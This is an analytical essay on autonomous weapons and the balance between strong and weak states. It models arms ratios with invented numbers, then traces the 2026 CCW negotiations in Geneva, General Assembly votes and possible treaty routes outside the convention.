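An example with invented numbers shows when autonomy would widen the gap between two states. A strong state has a budget of 100, a weak state has 10, and each weapon costs 1 to make. If neither has to pay for development, the strong state fields 100 weapons and the weak state fields 10, a ratio of 10:1.

If each state must first spend 5 on developing the software, the strong state has 95 left and the weak state has 5, so the ratio rises to 19:1. It rises because this fixed cost takes half of the weak state's budget but only a twentieth of the strong state's.

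| Who pays for the software | Strong state's weapons | Weak state's weapons | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody; development is free | 100 | 10 | 10:1 |
| Each state spends 5 | 95 | 5 | 19:1 |
| Each state spends 9 | 91 | 1 | 91:1 |
| Both buy or copy it at negligible cost | 100 | 10 | 10:1 |
| The strong state spends 5; the weak state copies the result | 95 | 10 | 9.5:1 |

If development cost 10, the weak state could field no weapons. Copying the software removes the disadvantage, and so does buying weapons if the price is low. But if an exporter charges 2 for each finished weapon, the weak state can afford only 5 and is no better off than if it had developed the software itself.

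Even when the software is free, the ratio only returns to 10:1, because the strong state can still buy ten times as many weapons. The main weakness in the claim that cheap autonomy makes states militarily equal is that rich states can buy more of the same cheap technology.

A weak state may nevertheless be safer, because it can deter an attack without being able to win a war. Suppose the strong state wants to seize an island but would give up if it expected to lose four ships. If the weak state's old weapons could sink no ships and each of its new ones can sink one, five new weapons can deter the invasion. The weak state is then more secure than before, even though the ratio of forces has worsened and it is outnumbered 19 to 1.

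This depends on the weapons surviving long enough to be used. The strong state could destroy them on the ground, or use some of its own 95 to intercept them. It also depends on the ships having crews. If they are uncrewed and cheap to replace, losing four may not deter the strong state, and the weak state will have to threaten something its opponent values more. The attacker's use of autonomy could therefore cancel part of the advantage it gives the defender.

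### Falling behind a neighbour while armed groups catch up

The Freetown warning about easy copying is compatible with the fear of a widening gap because "autonomous weapons" covers both very expensive systems and very cheap ones. The two would conflict if anyone could copy every autonomous weapon, since no great power could then keep its lead.

To include both in the same illustration, suppose the strong state spends 5 on advanced software that makes each of its 95 weapons as effective as three basic ones. Its force is now worth 285 basic weapons, while the weak state copies the basic software and fields 10, leaving it behind by 28.5 to 1. An armed group inside the weak state has a budget of 1. It could never have paid for development, but it can also copy the basic software, and it fields one weapon where it previously had none. The weak state has fallen further behind its neighbour and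 has also lost its monopoly on these weapons at home.

Pakistan said in its 2023 paper that costly arms races between states could put autonomous weapons in the hands of non-state actors. Costa Rica, which has no army, told the United Nations in 2024 that it was particularly worried about criminal groups, which could use autonomous weapons to protect drug shipments, control territory and attack the police. Fiji called the risk of non-state actors obtaining these weapons "particularly alarming" and wants a treaty to include rules against proliferation.

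An armed group can do serious damage without matching an army's strength, because the government has to protect every airport and power station while the group can choose one to attack. In May 2025 drones struck the airport and fuel depots in Port Sudan, which had served as the Sudanese government's wartime seat and the main entry point for aid. The army blamed the Rapid Support Forces. No public reporting shows that the drones selected their own targets, so this too is evidence about cheap long-range strikes, not autonomy. If the army is right about the Emirates, the attackers got their weapons from a richer state, not by copying a design from the internet.

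## Who writes the rules, and would a treaty narrow the gap?

A small state that buys cheap drones may become harder to attack, but it gains no say over the rules for using them. Many developing countries in Geneva complain that a few military powers can stop everyone else from writing those rules, since a treaty within the CCW needs the consent of the governments its supporters most want to restrain.

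### Why the same veto is worth more to some states

At the September 2026 preparatory meeting, Panama said the convention was at an impasse, partly because of "the instrumentalization of consensus as a power of a veto", according to the United Nations transcript. Sri Lanka said consensus was important but should not become an obstacle to progress. The parties last adopted a protocol in 2003.

Every party has the same veto, but a veto can only block new rules, which is what a state opposed to a treaty wants. If Sierra Leone blocks a text it considers too weak, it gets no text at all.

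Disputes over procedure can have the same effect. The 2025 annual meeting lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will. Just before the 2026 Review Conference, two annual meetings on mines and explosive remnants of war ended without adopting an agenda. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that Russia wanted observers to speak only at the end of the day, and to stop if any party complained that they were being political. Russia's main target was the European Union, which has used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. Ireland called the condition "a prospective veto" over what observers say, and the United States and Panama also objected.

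Consensus can also protect weak states. In September, Cuba resisted pressure over the original 1980 protocol on mines, which it still prefers to the stricter 1996 version. It said that a treaty can end only if all its members agree. Even a government with a small army has a reason to keep the consensus rule if it expects to lose a vote.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

In October 2026 Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a sixth protocol within a year. Their plan called for 25 days of talks in 2027, with a draft protocol due at that year's annual meeting (Løvold 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). The seven did not propose specific prohibitions. Negotiators would have started from the elements that the GGE adopted in September.

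Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was due to chair the conference's committee on autonomous weapons, circulated a slower plan on 23 October. According to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026), he suggested fifteen days of negotiations a year in 2027 and 2028, ending with a draft protocol.

The United States and Russia preferred open-ended discussions and voluntary guidelines. In September, Russia had told the preparatory meeting that full compliance with existing law would solve the problems conventional weapons cause. It complained that some countries and campaigners used humanitarian concerns, "very often invented ones", to justify bans. The American delegate supported a new mandate without mentioning a treaty and praised the GGE for clarifying how existing law applies.

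The conference opened on Monday 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda that day. By midweek, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted far more than half of the members as supporting a treaty. A clear majority backed Schialer's timetable, according to Løvold, and about a dozen states supported the one-year deadline.

The majority then gave up most of what it wanted. By Thursday evening the main parts of Schialer's proposal were in square brackets, which mark wording not yet agreed. On Friday afternoon a new draft called for a "framework protocol" that would mainly spell out existing law. Few delegates knew what that meant, since the CCW is itself a framework treaty. Overnight the wording changed to "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements".

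At about two in the morning on Saturday, delegates were considering a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". Its head of delegation had reportedly said that Moscow had not authorised negotiations of any kind. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed. The conference adopted the revised text before dawn.

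Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and his account of Russia's motives depends on what delegates told him because the drafting took place behind closed doors. News agencies agree on the result. The parties have until 2028 to draw up an instrument but did not commit to making it binding, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News.

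The word "elaborate" leaves room for a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly adopted a Russian-sponsored resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced a binding one five years later. But that committee was set up to write a convention, whereas the CCW parties will have to settle the legal status of their instrument by consensus, so Russia and the United States can each block a protocol in 2028.

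Any state that supported a treaty could have blocked the November text, and Stop Killer Robots had urged states to reject any mandate that did not specify a protocol. None did, probably because the GGE would then have had no mandate at all. One diplomat told AFP that the military powers had imposed many obstacles to a protocol, "but at least it remains a possibility" (quoted in Geo News, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, 2026). The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided, called the mandate "a significant step forward" (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026).

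The conference is good evidence that a few military powers can overrule a majority on autonomous weapons, but weaker evidence of a conflict between North and South. Three of the seven states behind the one-year plan are European, and Brazil drafted its joint statements with Ireland and Norway.

### Who speaks in Geneva

Uneven participation, as well as the consensus rule, limits some countries' influence. At the GGE's March 2026 session, Automated Decision Research, which monitors the talks for Stop Killer Robots, recorded 49 countries speaking for themselves or for a group. Russia, Austria, Pakistan, the United States and Brazil each spoke ten times or more. None of the 25 countries the monitors name as most active is African.

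The number of speeches is a crude measure of influence. When one delegate speaks for the African Group, the monitors count one speech, although it represents many governments. But a group has to agree on its statement beforehand. If Russia proposes deleting a phrase during the meeting, a delegation with its own lawyer can answer immediately, while a group's coordinator may need to consult the other members.

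Small missions in Geneva often have only a few diplomats, who also cover trade, health, refugees and human rights. A sponsorship programme pays for some delegates to attend, and Germany contributed €50,000 to it in 2026. That could pay for a few trips but not for a year-round legal team. South Africa told the preparatory meeting that it hoped for "even stronger participation" from the convention's African parties.

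The Non-Aligned Movement also missed an opportunity when it failed to present a candidate for the conference presidency. The president leads consultations and decides when to put a compromise to delegates. The loss may have been small, because Peru, a member of the movement, wrote the draft mandate and ran the consultations alongside the Swiss president. Neither Peru nor the president could overcome an objection from Russia.

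States outside the CCW have no part in its consensus decisions, however many diplomats they have. Nigeria's defence minister, Christopher Musa, called for "effective rules that preserve meaningful human control" at an event in New York in September 2026. But Nigeria had no part in the consensus two months later because it has not ratified the convention. Ratifying would give it a part in future decisions.

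Joint statements help small delegations be heard. Brazil's declaration on the rolling text had 42 supporters in September 2025, and an updated version a year later had 47. But by then only 76 states had backed negotiations on that text, far fewer than the 130 that have at some point expressed support for a binding instrument. Some of the others may have disliked the text, and some may not have spoken.

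### Votes and interests within the Global South

Every UN member has a vote in the General Assembly, and no state has a veto. The Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, has voted on a resolution about autonomous weapons each year since 2023.

| Year | In favour | Against | Abstained | States against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
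| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

Support has stayed about the same while the requests have become more ambitious. The 2023 resolution mainly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. In 2026 the committee called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument", as Løvold reports. It did not say that the instrument had to be binding, so the 163 votes in favour cannot all be counted as support for a treaty. The United States supported the first resolution and opposed the last two.

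India moved in the other direction and was no longer among the opponents in 2026, but it still has reservations. In September it told the preparatory meeting that work on a specific instrument should not lead to "a fragmentation of the normative sphere", and it called the CCW the appropriate forum. India may fear separate rules for different groups of states, or special rules for autonomous weapons that depart from general humanitarian law. Either way, it would have much more influence in the CCW, where it can block decisions, than in a forum where it has one vote among 193.

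Arms sales probably explain some of the hesitation. The eight states that abstained in 2023 included China, Iran, Israel, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates, which all make armed drones. But exporters do not necessarily oppose further talks. Turkey, whose customers include several African governments, told the GGE in September 2026 that the elements would be a "solid basis" for work under a future mandate, according to the UN transcript.

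A government that buys drones can support a treaty more easily. Nigeria has flown armed Chinese drones against insurgents for years, but people pilot them remotely, so a treaty on autonomous weapons would not ground them. Nigeria's interests could change if manufacturers start selling autonomous versions and it comes to depend on them.

Supporters of negotiations also want different things. Cuba wants to ban autonomous weapons altogether and regulate semi-autonomous ones. Sri Lanka and Palestine would ban autonomous weapons that operate outside human control or target people. Argentina asked for clear rules but did not say they should be binding. South Africa said discussions should continue until the parties agreed on a negotiating mandate, a less urgent position than that of the African Group, which said the existing text was ready for negotiations.

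### Treaties without the main military powers

The United States defends the CCW partly because it includes "all of the key countries". Japan has similarly argued that rules will be more effective if the major players help write them. On this view, a treaty without Russia and the United States would restrict only countries that were already unlikely to dominate others with autonomous weapons.

Mines are a useful comparison. In 1996 the CCW parties tightened their protocol on mines but did not ban antipersonnel ones, so Canada invited willing states to write a ban outside the convention. They finished it in 1997, and more than 160 states have joined. China, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States have not, so the ban does not bind them. But India does belong to the weaker CCW protocol, which has changed what it does with its mines. India says it has made all its existing antipersonnel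 mines detectable and does not produce undetectable ones.

The ban on antipersonnel mines influenced some governments outside it. Legal trade in the mines almost stopped, and the United States hardly used them for three decades, although it sent some to Ukraine in 2024. But Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have since left the treaty because they fear Russia. They decided it was too dangerous to give up a cheap defensive weapon that their much stronger neighbour still uses. A small state next to a power with autonomous weapons might also decide that giving up such weapons is too dangerous.

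Norway led a similar process for cluster munitions after the CCW failed to agree on negotiations in 2006. Nearly 40 African states backed a strong ban at a conference in Zambia in 2008, and more than a hundred countries adopted the treaty in Dublin two months later. Developing countries had more influence in that process than the consensus rule in Geneva usually allows. Løvold reports that Grete Herlofson, head of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and others before the 2026 conference to prepare a parallel process for autonomous weapons, inspired by these two treaties.

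The General Assembly offers another route, and Caribbean and African states outside the CCW could take part fully in it. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international weapons sales. Supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3. China abstained but joined in 2020, so a major power can later accept a treaty it did not vote for. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons is less encouraging, since no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

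Palestine suggested an option within the CCW. Under Article 8 of the convention, a majority of parties can call a conference on a new protocol, to which all states must be invited. A majority is 65, and by September 2026, 70 parties had said they were ready to negotiate. But the conference would have to adopt the protocol "in the same manner as this Convention", which states adopted by consensus in 1980. The majority could therefore probably start negotiations, but not adopt a protocol if another state objected.

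### What a treaty would do to the military balance

Even a CCW protocol would bind only the states that ratify it. Consensus makes ratification by the main military powers more likely, because they will have removed whatever they could not accept. The American delegate noted in September that the United States belongs to all five existing protocols. But consensus usually also weakens the text, and a protocol that merely restates existing law would do little to change the balance between states.

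A treaty could also preserve the leading states' advantage. If it allowed any autonomous weapon that had passed extensive testing and legal review, the cost of compliance would take a larger share of a small military's budget than of a large one's, as the fixed cost of developing software does. Shared testing centres or help with legal reviews could reduce the cost, but neither the seven-state proposal nor the November mandate is known to provide for them.

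A treaty could deprive weak states of a cheap defence, depending on which targets it prohibits. The complete ban that Cuba wants would rule out an autonomous weapon that a small island might use to sink a stronger state's invading ship. The rules that the Red Cross wants would allow the island to keep that weapon, but would prohibit the stronger state from sending autonomous weapons to hunt the island's soldiers. The Red Cross version would therefore do more for a weak state that fears invasion, provided the stronger state joined the treaty and complied.

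Compliance would be hard to check. Inspectors can count mines in a warehouse, but a software update may turn a drone that needs a pilot into one that chooses its own targets. A powerful state could join the treaty and secretly keep the software, and a small state would have little chance of finding out before a war. A government considering a ban therefore has to ask what it would lose if a stronger rival cheated.

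The case for a treaty is stronger where two weak states mainly fear each other. If they would otherwise enter an autonomous arms race that neither can afford, a mutual ban could leave them just as secure for less money, even if the great powers stayed out. They could agree on one without Russia's consent, though it would not narrow their gap with the great powers.
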